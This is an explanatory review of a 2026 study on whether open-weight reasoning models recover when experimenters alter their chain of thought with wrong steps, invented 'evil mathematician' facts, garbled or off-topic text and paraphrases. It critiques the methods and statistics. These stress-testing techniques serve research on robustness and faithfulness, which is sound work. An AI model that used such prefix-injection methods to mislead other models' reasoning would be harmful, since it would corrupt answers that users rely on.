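# Testing whether reasoning language models recover when their chain of thought is altered

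## What the study asked and what came before it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked whether a model still reaches the right answer when someone alters that chain of thought partway through. They posted the paper on 7 February 2026 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), changed their reasoning in seven ways, and let each model continue from the changed text. The models mostly recovered, meaning that they still reached the correct answer. They did less well after a paraphrase that changed the style of their reasoning but kept its content. After an alteration, they often wrote a longer chain of thought before answering.

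### How a model continues from text it did not write

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chat models work the same way, with special markers in the text to show which parts belong to the user and which to the model.

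Reasoning models have one more pair of markers. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the chain of thought sits between an opening and a closing marker, and the response to the user comes after the closing one. Von Recum and colleagues count a model as a reasoning model if its developers used reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) to train it to write long chains of thought, or if they distilled it from such a model, which means training it to imitate that model's output. Several of the models in their study are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model.

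A trace is the chain of thought from one run on one problem. Altering a trace is technically easy because the model's progress carries over from one token to the next only through the text and through internal values that the computer can recalculate from the text. An experimenter can cut a trace off at some point, change a sentence, leave out the closing marker and give the result back as the opening of the model's own turn. This text is called the prefix, and the deliberate change is called the intervention. The model computes its next token from the altered prefix just as it would from an unaltered one, because it has no copy of the original wording to check against.

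In an example from *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B had to calculate a worker's pay for the week. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and she worked 45 hours. After Llama had begun a solution, a second model inserted an error that put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, or $15 an hour, which would have led to a total of $475 instead of $460. Without being told that anything was wrong, Llama continued by pointing out that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate to $12.

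*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that language models without reasoning training often fail to correct errors in their own turn that they can correct in the user's message. Tsui placed identical errors in one or the other. In Tsui's illustration, the model answered 2 when the user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but stopped without correcting the claim when it appeared in the model's own turn. Tsui measures the gap as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the error in the model's turn to accuracy with the error in the user's message. A gap of 0% means that placement makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn although it can correct the same error in the user's message. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small or negative gap. On grade-school maths problems, it was 68.9% for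 Llama 3.3 70B and −3.1% for the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it.

With most closed models, outsiders cannot write the beginning of the model's turn, as both Tsui and Silver's group note, so experiments of this kind mainly use open-weight models.

### Why anyone would do this

Some of the motives are practical. Models make mistakes in the middle of a chain of thought, and their later reasoning may build on those mistakes. Models that use tools while they reason, such as web search or a code interpreter, also take in outside text that can be irrelevant, garbled or planted by an attacker. Inserting a paragraph of Wikipedia into a maths solution only roughly resembles returning a bad search result, but the experimenter knows exactly what went wrong and where.

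The other motive is older and comes from research on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If changing the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a set of tests on this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter assistant model had written for multiple-choice questions, used another model to rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and had the assistant continue from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole people has at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. The altered version changed the 24% to 20%. The assistant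 then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The effect of such mistakes depended heavily on the task. Algebra word problems scored 0.52 and easy school science questions 0.07 on a measure that rises with the share of answers that change. Lanham's group also tried paraphrasing, which hardly changed accuracy, so the earlier work gave no reason to expect the weakness that von Recum's group found under paraphrase. However, the chains of thought in 2023 were very short, averaging four sentences.

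The two groups interpret the same outcome differently. Lanham's group took a changed answer as evidence that the model used its reasoning, while von Recum's group counts an answer that stays correct as recovery. An answer that stays correct can also mean that the model did not depend on the altered text.

### Early work on self-correction

Two papers from autumn 2023 set the expectations that the 2026 study tests. Both found discouraging results in models without reasoning training.

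*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang's group traced some of those gains to a flaw in the set-up: the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Without that help, accuracy fell. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The net loss over both rounds was only 13 answers out of 200, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all four models tested on these problems. The drop was much larger for GPT-3.5 on a test of common sense, where one round took it from 75.8% to 38.1%. When GPT-3.5 changed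 an answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

Models might fail at this because they can't see the mistake, or because they see it but can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two possibilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five kinds of puzzle, each labelled with the position of its first logical error, if it had one. People labelled the traces for four of the puzzles and agreed with each other almost perfectly, so the mistakes are not subtle. In one trace, the task is to put *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* in alphabetical order. The fourth step lists the order so far but leaves out *hypochlorite*. That step is the mistake, even though the word comes back in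 the fifth step and the final answer is correct.

To test correction on its own, Tyen's group told PaLM 2 where the first error was and had it write a different version of that step and continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and in every puzzle it beat restarting from a random step. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location supplied, so "can correct them" is generous. Still, finding the error was clearly a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4 had the best overall score for locating mistakes, at 52.9%.

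### Running the error-finding test on reasoning models

Von Recum's group first tested newer models on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which the model reads a finished trace and has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Here are some of the scores they report, in per cent. Dyck languages are puzzles about closing nested brackets in the right order.

| Model | Dyck languages | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking shuffled objects | Word sorting |
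|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (no reasoning training) | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.3 | 14.0 | 70.8 | 54.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |

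OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight QwQ-32B score far higher than GPT-4 on the bracket puzzles and well above it on word sorting. The authors conclude that reasoning models substantially outperform the older kind. That seems right in general, but the comparison with GPT-4 is looser than the table makes it look.

GPT-4 had three solved examples in its prompt (few-shot), while the reasoning models had none (zero-shot), which probably favours GPT-4. A second difference favours the reasoning models and seems to me more important.

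## Choosing the models, the problems and the points of intervention

Von Recum and colleagues kept a problem only if every model in the study had solved it, so the set of test problems depended on which models they chose.

### The nine models

The results cover nine models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
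| R1-Distill-Qwen, in four sizes | DeepSeek | 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama | DeepSeek | 8B |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | 8B |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | 14B |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | 32B |
| QwQ | Alibaba's Qwen team | 32B |

This list follows the figures and result tables. The paper's text includes Phi-4-reasoning among the nine models and omits R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Some analyses are also narrower than the main results. For example, the plot of doubt by model shows only five models, none larger than 14B.

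Five of the nine models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they probably shouldn't count as five independent observations. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models and found that distilled models inherit their teacher's weakness at recovering, even when they train only on traces in which the teacher got the right answer.

All nine models date from the first half of 2025, and by late 2026 they are far behind the best models, open or closed. Newer open models can be tested in the same way. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, though they mainly measured whether the models noticed. They had to leave out the leading closed models because outsiders cannot write the beginning of those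 models' turns. The companies that make those models could run the test, but everyone else has to extrapolate from open models. Li and Goyal found little relation between a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks and how well it recovers, so such extrapolation is risky.

### From 150,581 problems to 600

The maths problems come from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems with reference answers. Its olympiad section has 150,581 problems. Von Recum's group kept the 2,360 (about 1.6%, own calculation) whose reference answer a program could read as a single number. Software can mark millions of attempts when the answers are numerical, but this rule excludes proofs and problems whose answer is a formula.

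The group then dropped the problems that the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had got wrong. They didn't have to run that model because the public dataset GeneralThoughts already contained its traces. Finally, they ran all nine models on the remaining problems and selected 600 that every model answered correctly.

They also made some smaller cuts. The 20 most common answers accounted for 52.78% of responses, so a model whose reasoning had gone wrong could still do fairly well by guessing a common number. To prevent this, they kept at most 20 problems for each distinct answer. With 600 problems, a model that always gave the same number would be right at most 3.3% of the time (own calculation). They also discarded traces without a closing marker and the longest 2% of traces. The length cut probably removed some of the harder cases, because reasoning models tend to write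 more when they struggle.

The same rule of unanimous success left 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The science problems come from SciBench, which is college-level, and JEEBench, which draws on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The logic problems come from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of puzzles that earlier language models found difficult. Three are the same kinds of task as in BIG-Bench Mistake: closing brackets, putting objects in order from clues, and tracking objects as people swap them. The other two involve judging whether one event caused another and whether an argument is valid.

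### What the selection rule buys and what it costs

The rule is meant to ensure that when a model fails after an intervention, the intervention caused the failure, since the model can otherwise solve the problem. The rule also gives all nine models the same problems, so a gap between two models can't come from one having an easier set.

The main drawback is that the test contains only problems that the weakest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved, although QwQ-32B has more than 20 times as many parameters. Most scores are therefore near the maximum. After the mildest intervention, in which another model adds one correct step a tenth of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B still got 99.4% of its continuations right on maths. Such high scores make it hard to tell strong models apart. They also provide no evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability, where a wrong step may do more damage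 because the model depends more on its written reasoning.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, because they wanted to know which sentences in a trace matter most for the final answer. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems, picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. On such problems, a single sentence can noticeably raise or lower the chance of a right answer. But ten problems are very few, and at these success rates many continuations are needed to separate the effect of a change from luck. They sampled 100 for each sentence.

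The rule for selecting problems can substantially affect the measured recovery rate. Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning with the opening of its own reasoning about a different question, then checked whether it still solved the original one. They tested 15 models on a shared set of problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They also tested each model on an individual set of problems that it had solved at least once, regardless of how the other models had done. On maths, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered 69.8% of the time on the shared set and 45.6% on its individual set. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 79.7% and 62.6%. All 15 models did worse on the individual sets, by between 8 and 32 percentage points (own calculation).

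The rule in von Recum and colleagues lies between these two. Every model had to solve the problem, which favours easy problems, but each had to solve it only once.

One success is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem reliably. Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems, with a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half. On average it will solve 45 of the easier problems and 15 of the harder ones, so a filter that keeps the problems solved once will keep 60. If the model attempts those 60 again, it will solve about 45, or 75%, even if its chain of thought is not altered. The drop should be smaller in the actual experiment, because the model continues from the first part of a trace that led to the right answer, and it should shrink as the model keeps more of that trace.

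The smallest model's results suggest that this is a real problem. On the logic puzzles, when one correct step from another model was inserted at the earliest point, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got only 64.6% of its continuations right, while the other eight models scored between 94.1% and 99.7%. The small model probably solved many of these puzzles by luck the first time, especially as the questions about causes and valid arguments have only two possible answers. That is more likely than one harmless step ruining a third of its attempts. The cap on common answers applied to the maths problems, so it doesn't guard against lucky guesses on the logic puzzles.

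Something similar seems to have happened to a much stronger model on the science problems. For six of the seven interventions, QwQ-32B got between 91.4% and 93.6% of its continuations right at every point in the trace. Because the score hardly varied across these interventions and points, it looks like the model's ordinary success rate on those problems. A control in which the model continued from the same text without any edits would have shown whether it was, but the study didn't include one.

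### Where to cut a trace

Reasoning models usually separate the steps of their reasoning with a blank line, which is two newline characters in a row. Von Recum's group split each trace at these points into steps $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$. They then gave each step a timestep, which is the share of the trace's characters that the model had written by the end of that step:

$$t_i = \frac{|R_1| + |R_2| + \dots + |R_i|}{|R_1| + |R_2| + \dots + |R_n|}$$

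Here $|R_i|$ is the number of characters in step $i$. For each of five target timesteps (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), the authors cut the trace after the step whose timestep was closest.

Take an invented trace of 1,000 characters, in which a model works out how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 7.

| Step | What the model writes | Characters | Running total | Timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
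| 1 | Restates the problem | 120 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Finds the smallest such number, 14, and the largest, 98 | 200 | 320 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Calculates (98 − 14) / 7 + 1 = 13 | 340 | 660 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Checks the result by listing the numbers | 240 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Concludes that the answer is 13 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

For the target t = 0.3, the closest step is step 2, at 0.32. The experimenter keeps steps 1 and 2, deletes the rest, and makes the change at the end of the remaining text. (Paraphrasing instead rewrites everything up to the cut.) The model then has to redo the calculation in step 3 from the altered text. Except in one side experiment that swapped models, each model continued only from its own traces.

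In this example the targets 0.5 and 0.7 both fall on step 3, so they would give the same cut. That should be rare in practice, since real traces are much longer. Bogdan and colleagues studied traces that averaged 144 sentences. They preferred single sentences as the unit because a paragraph is more likely to combine several reasoning steps. Von Recum and colleagues use a coarser unit, so replacing "one step" may remove a single line of algebra in one trace and a whole argument in another.

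A timestep measures how much text the model has written, not how far it has got with the problem. In the invented trace the answer appears in step 3, so at t = 0.9 the model has already found and checked it, and may only have to repeat a number to recover. The authors evidently expected such cases, because they instructed the paraphrasing model to stop before the final answer if the trace already contains it. Bogdan and colleagues dealt with the problem by ignoring the part of each trace after the model had settled on an answer, defined as giving the same answer in more than 98% of continuations. Li and Goyal cut the trace at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of its length, so even their latest cut left a fifth of the original reasoning undone.

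One of the study's main findings is that early interventions do more harm than late ones. But cutting the chain of thought early also leaves the model more of the problem to solve, and so more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Accuracy would therefore probably rise somewhat from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9 even if the interventions did nothing.

### The size of the experiment

Seven interventions at five timesteps give 35 altered versions of each original trace. The models continued each version eight times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the continuations could differ. That makes 280 continuations for each problem and model, or 2,915,640 for 1,157 problems and nine models (own calculation). Von Recum and colleagues give 2.923 million because they round the 1,512,000 continuations for the maths problems to 1.52 million before adding the other two sets.

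The number of continuations makes the results look more precise than they are. All the continuations start from 10,413 original traces, one for each problem and model (own calculation), and eight continuations of the same altered text have a lot in common. The number of problems is a better guide to precision for a given model, intervention and timestep. If a model recovers on 90% of the problems, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 percentage points for the 600 maths problems, ±3.3 for logic and ±3.9 for science (own calculation). A gap of a point or two between models on a single chart could easily be noise.

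## Writing the seven interventions and checking them

After cutting a trace, von Recum and colleagues changed it in one of seven ways. Benign changes are meant to leave the reasoning correct, neutral ones add noise, and adversarial ones are meant to mislead the model. Five of the seven require a language model to write them, and the group used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model without reasoning training.

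| Group | Intervention | Change to the prefix | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Continuation | Adds one correct step | Qwen |
| Benign | Paraphrase | Rewrites every step so far | Qwen |
| Neutral | Random characters | Garbles the last step | A program |
| Neutral | Wikipedia text | Replaces the last step with a paragraph | A program |
| Adversarial | Wrong continuation | Adds one wrong step | Qwen |
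| Adversarial | Invented fact | Adds one false mathematical statement | Qwen |
| Adversarial | Unrelated chain of thought | Replaces the last step with a sentence on another topic | Qwen |

The paper illustrates all seven with the same problem. Putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. What is the original? The extra 5 adds 500, so if the original is N,

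$$500 + N = 9N - 12$$

This gives 8N = 512, so N = 64. As a check, 564 is 12 less than 9 × 64 = 576.

By t = 0.3, where the example trace stops, the model had restated the problem, suggested writing the number as 10a + b (where a and b are the digits), and raised the possibility of a simpler way, but it had not yet written an equation. The paper gives R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's replies to four of the seven changes.

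### Benign changes

The continuation intervention tests whether a correct step in a different style disrupts a model's reasoning. The prompt told Qwen to act as an expert mathematician and write only the next step towards the solution. Qwen correctly wrote that the three-digit number is 500 + 10a + b. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began its reply with "Wait", then accepted the step and tested it on 23, which becomes 523.

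The paraphrase is meant to test whether a model depends on the wording of its reasoning. Qwen had to reword the whole prefix while keeping all the information and the order of the steps. The result is more formal, with no "Hmm" or "Let me see". It also advances the solution slightly, replacing a passing thought about a simpler way with a plan to call the number N and use N in the calculations. Most readers would probably still call the two versions equivalent.

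### Neutral changes

To garble a step, a program inserts one random character for every two original characters, so a third of the resulting text is random. The original characters all stay in order, so a patient reader can make out the authors' example, although they describe the garbled text as unreadable. The example begins `If ;I wr{iteT a a5 Einjx fTGronqt`, and the full sentence is: if I write a 5 in front of this two-digit number, it becomes a three-digit number. A model that recovers may therefore have either ignored the step or read it.

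This intervention tests whether a model can ignore fluent but irrelevant text. The Wikipedia paragraph in the example is about the limits on the US government's power to end slavery before 1865. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified it as unrelated to a two-digit number and went back to the problem.

A bad search result would normally be added to the model's own reasoning, but the paragraph in this intervention replaces the last step. In the previous section's invented trace about two-digit numbers divisible by 7, intervening at t = 0.3 would delete the step that found 14 and 98, so the model would have to find them again. If it then failed, either the distraction or the missing step could be the cause.

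### Adversarial changes

The unrelated chain of thought also replaces the last step, but it reads like the model's own reasoning. Qwen received a random topic from a list of 100 and wrote one sentence that started with a phrase such as "Okay, so I need to". In the example, the topic is how bias gets into machine-learning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first continued on that topic, bringing up facial recognition systems trained mostly on light-skinned people. It then identified this as a digression and returned to the problem.

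The topics are meant to be unrelated to maths problems, but the list includes knot theory, the Riemann hypothesis and the foundations of probability. It also includes the laws of thermodynamics, which could be relevant to a college science problem. These overlaps probably affect few of the results.

For the invented fact, the prompt told Qwen to act as an "evil mathematician" and make up a theorem, lemma, corollary or definition that looked helpful but was completely false. Qwen generated the claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. For 64, this would make 9 × 64 equal to 564 − 10 = 554, but it is 576. The claim is false for every two-digit number, because 9N = 490 + N only when N = 61.25.

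R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected the claim by going back to the problem, which specifies 12 less than nine times the number. The model could reject it without testing any number, because the claim contradicts the problem (together they imply that 500 = 478). An error that fitted the problem better would have been a harder test.

The wrong continuation used the same evil role. Qwen had to write a wrong next step that sounded plausible and matched the style of the earlier steps. In the example, it wrote that the three-digit number is 500 plus the original number, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number".

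This step is correct. It restates the problem's condition, which holds for N = 64. It should even help the model more than the benign continuation does, because it gives the whole equation in words rather than only the left side. The paper doesn't show how R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded to this step.

This could be a one-off mistake in choosing examples. But the example was chosen to illustrate the intervention, so it raises the question of how many of the other steps meant to be wrong actually were.

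### What unverified errors do to the results

If some of the "wrong" steps are correct, the model has nothing to recover from, and its right answers still count as recoveries. Let $w$ be the share of supposedly wrong steps that really are wrong, and $v$ the share of supposedly correct steps that are wrong. Suppose that a model gets a share $r_c$ of its continuations right after a correct step and $r_w$ after a wrong one. If the mislabelled steps are otherwise typical, then

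$$\text{measured gap} = (w - v)(r_c - r_w)$$

With perfect labels, $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, so the measured gap equals the real gap. Any mislabelling shrinks the measured gap and makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, a model that scores 98% after correct steps and 80% after wrong ones has a real gap of 18 points. If 30% of the "wrong" steps are correct, the measured gap is 12.6 points.

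The appendix describes checks on the paraphrases and on the classifier that labels expressions of doubt, but none on whether the wrong steps and invented facts were false or whether the benign steps were correct. Some failures are likely, because Qwen's prompts contained the problem and the reasoning so far but not the reference answer, and a model that can't solve an olympiad problem may write something true when asked to write something false. The two kinds of error also overlap, because the prompt for the invented fact let Qwen write a wrong continuation instead if the previous step was plain algebra.

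On the maths problems at t = 0.1, the nine models on average got 96.0% of their continuations right after a correct step, 95.3% after a "wrong" one and 96.1% after an invented fact (own calculation). These scores can't show whether the models recover very well or whether most of the "wrong" steps are actually right.

Still, the mislabelling would have to be very common to overturn the main finding on maths. The average gap between the correct and wrong steps is about 0.6 points before rounding. Assuming all the benign steps were correct, the real gap would still be small: 1.3 points if only half of the steps labelled wrong were wrong, and 3.2 points if only a fifth were (own calculation).

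Whether the wrong steps are actually wrong matters more for weak models. At the same timestep, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 64.6% of the logic puzzles after a correct step and 56.9% after a wrong one, so at least some of the wrong steps probably did harm. If half of them were correct, the real gap would be about 15 points instead of 8 (own calculation).

### How others made sure that their errors were errors

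Two datasets give an idea of how often a language model fails to write an error on request. Both test process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite correct maths solutions to include errors. Volunteers checked a tenth of the dataset and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove the failures. Gemini accepted 92.7%. Some of the 7.3% it rejected may still have been real errors, because it also rejected errors of the wrong type. Three people repeated the check on a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time.

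A failure rate of 7% or 8% would shrink a measured gap by less than a tenth. Qwen's rate was probably higher, because GPT-4o worked from a complete, correct solution and its answer, while Qwen had only the first part of a trace.

A safer method is to generate the error with a program. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the result of an equation by rule, for example from 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15. A step changed this way is always wrong, but it can be so absurd that a model can reject it without following the reasoning. In another of their rule-based changes, a remark attributed to the problem's author gives three-quarters of a 4,000-gallon water tank as −8,528.

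In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the inserted error more natural. They gave GPT-5 the question and the correct answer and had it write the opening of a chain of thought, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible calculation, and stop there. Their prompt gives 3 × 12 = 38 as an example. Anyone can check such a mistake with a calculator, but the method covers only arithmetic and does not use the tested model's own trace.

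Errors of logic are harder to verify. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that builds correct chains of reasoning from templates, corrupts one step, and uses a symbolic prover (a program that applies formal rules of inference) to recalculate everything after it. Further checks confirm that the corrupted step is the first invalid one. This method gives much more certainty, but it only works for reasoning in a formal notation, and reasoning models write their traces mostly in loose prose.

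Insertions meant to be harmless also need checking, because they can contain mistakes. Aravindan and Kejriwal had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 pad correct solutions with unnecessary remarks. In their example, Rachel is 19 and Leah is 15 in 2023, and the padding says that in 2025 Rachel will turn 22 and Leah will be 19. The correct ages are 21 and 17.

### The check on the paraphrases

Von Recum and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. They gave GPT-5.1 the problem, the original reasoning and the paraphrase, and asked whether the two versions contained logically equivalent steps. Of the 100 traces from each domain, it judged 93% equivalent in maths, 98% in science and 92% in logic. They also say they compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand, but don't report the result.

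Another language model judged that most paraphrases kept the content. The samples are small, and the 93% for maths is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 97% (own calculation). In the failures, the authors found that maths and logic traces contain more intricate arguments, and that paraphrasing sometimes lost or altered the details. This may explain some of the wrong answers that followed, although the authors attribute them mainly to the loss of phrases expressing doubt.

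A bigger problem in comparing the interventions is that paraphrasing rewrites the whole prefix, while the others add or change a single step. At t = 0.9, about nine-tenths of the original trace is reworded. If paraphrasing does more damage than a false statement, the reason could be the change of style or just the amount of changed text.

The comparison between timesteps has a similar flaw. A later paraphrase changes more of the text, which may partly cancel out the advantage of a late cut. Paraphrasing only the last step would have made the comparison fairer.

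### Checks to make before using an intervention

Most of these problems are cheap to catch before sampling millions of continuations. A tester should:

- Check the inserted steps against a full solution, including the ones that are supposed to be correct. A program can do this for arithmetic. For anything else, people should read a random sample and publish the failure rate.
- Make sure that the error would change the answer if the model followed it. In the example, saying "12 more" instead of "12 less" gives 500 + N = 9N + 12, and so N = 61. That is wrong but plausible, and a final answer of 61 would suggest that the model had adopted the error. The overtime error that Silver's group inserted works in the same way.
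- Search the inserted text for the final answer. Unlike the paraphrasing prompt, the prompt for the continuation did not tell Qwen to leave the answer out, so a "next step" at t = 0.9 could simply give it away.
- Record how much text each intervention adds, deletes and rewrites, and keep these amounts similar for any interventions whose effects are to be compared.
- Let the model continue from the unedited prefix as well. Aravindan and Kejriwal did this for every problem, which let them subtract the mistakes that a model makes anyway.

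## Scoring the answers, and how often the models recovered

Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from every altered prefix and marked each final answer right or wrong. How they combined the eight marks into one score affects how robust the models look.

### Three ways to score eight continuations

Let $K$ be the number of correct continuations out of eight. On a given problem, a model is at-least-once robust if $K \ge 1$, majority robust if $K \ge 5$, and all robust if $K = 8$. Each score is the share of problems on which the model meets the condition.

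The authors focus on majority robustness because it is less sensitive to the odd answer that goes wrong by chance. However, someone who runs a model only once also gets those odd wrong answers. Suppose that every continuation has the same chance $p$ of being correct, independently of the others. The expected majority robustness is then

$$P(K \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{8-k}$$

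Here are all three scores for a few values of $p$, in per cent (own calculation):

| Chance that a continuation is correct | At least 1 of 8 | At least 5 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every problem | 100.0 | 99.5 | 43.0 |
| 80% on every problem | 100.0 | 94.4 | 16.8 |
| 60% on every problem | 99.9 | 59.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% on every problem | 99.6 | 36.3 | 0.4 |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the problems, 0% on the rest | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

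A model that fails one time in ten on every problem has a majority robustness of 99.5%, so an intervention that lowered its success rate from 100% to 90% would lower the score by only half a point. When the success rate is below about 60%, the score is lower than the success rate, and a model that is right half the time scores 36.3%.

The model in the last row also gets 90% of its continuations right, but all its failures are on the same problems, so the three scores are equal. Converting majority robustness into an ordinary success rate therefore requires knowing how the failures are spread over the problems.

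### What the tables in the appendix contain

The paper's main charts plot majority robustness. The appendix tables give a mean and standard deviation for every model, intervention and timestep. The paper calls these values "robustness metrics", but they must be plain accuracies, meaning the share of single continuations that are correct.

One entry for the logic puzzles shows that the score counts individual continuations rather than puzzles. After a wrong step at t = 0.9, EXAONE-Deep-32B has a mean of 1.000 and a standard deviation of 0.020 on the 326 puzzles. This fits one wrong answer among 326 × 8 = 2,608 continuations (own calculation). If the score counted puzzles, a single failure would give a mean of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.055. The recovery figures below are also accuracies over continuations unless the text says otherwise.

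The standard deviations are easy to misread as margins of error. The entry for EXAONE on maths after an unrelated opening at t = 0.1 is 0.487 ± 0.500, which seems to allow almost any value. But for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the mean:

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.487$, the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.500, regardless of the number of continuations sampled. It measures how much single outcomes differ from each other. A margin of error measures how far the mean might be from its true value, and it shrinks as the number of problems grows.

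The eight continuations of one problem complicate the calculation because they tend to succeed or fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, quotes a rule for this: first average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error from those averages. It also gives a formula for how much the repeated answers inflate the variance of the mean. With eight continuations per problem,

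$$\text{inflation} = 1 + 7\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between continuations of the same problem. If $\rho = 0$, all 4,800 maths continuations count as independent and the 95% margin for EXAONE's 48.7% is ±1.4 percentage points. If $\rho = 1$, only the 600 problems count and the margin is ±4.0 points (own calculation). The truth lies somewhere between. To narrow it down, one would need the results for each problem, which the tables don't include.

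### Results on the maths problems

Wrong steps and invented facts had little effect. Six of the nine models scored above 96% at every timestep with either type of change. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored between 93.3% and 94.7%, R1-Distill-Llama-8B between 91.7% and 99.1%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B between 81.6% and 93.7%. As the previous section explained, some of the inserted steps were probably correct, which would make the models look a little more robust than they are.

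The table below gives the average accuracy of the nine models after each intervention, in per cent (own calculation).

| Intervention | Maths, t = 0.1 | Maths, t = 0.9 | Science, t = 0.1 | Logic, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 93.8 |
| Paraphrase | 86.5 | 96.3 | 77.0 | 88.9 |
| Random characters | 93.0 | 96.7 | 86.6 | 92.2 |
| Wikipedia text | 90.7 | 92.3 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
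| Wrong step | 95.3 | 98.1 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Invented fact | 96.1 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| Unrelated chain of thought | 86.2 | 93.5 | 79.9 | 74.6 |

Von Recum and colleagues write that the models performed similarly across the interventions and that only paraphrasing generally lowered scores. The maths averages don't quite fit this. At t = 0.1, the average is 86.2% with the unrelated opening and 86.5% with the paraphrase. From t = 0.5 onwards, both the unrelated opening and the Wikipedia text lower the average more than the paraphrase does.

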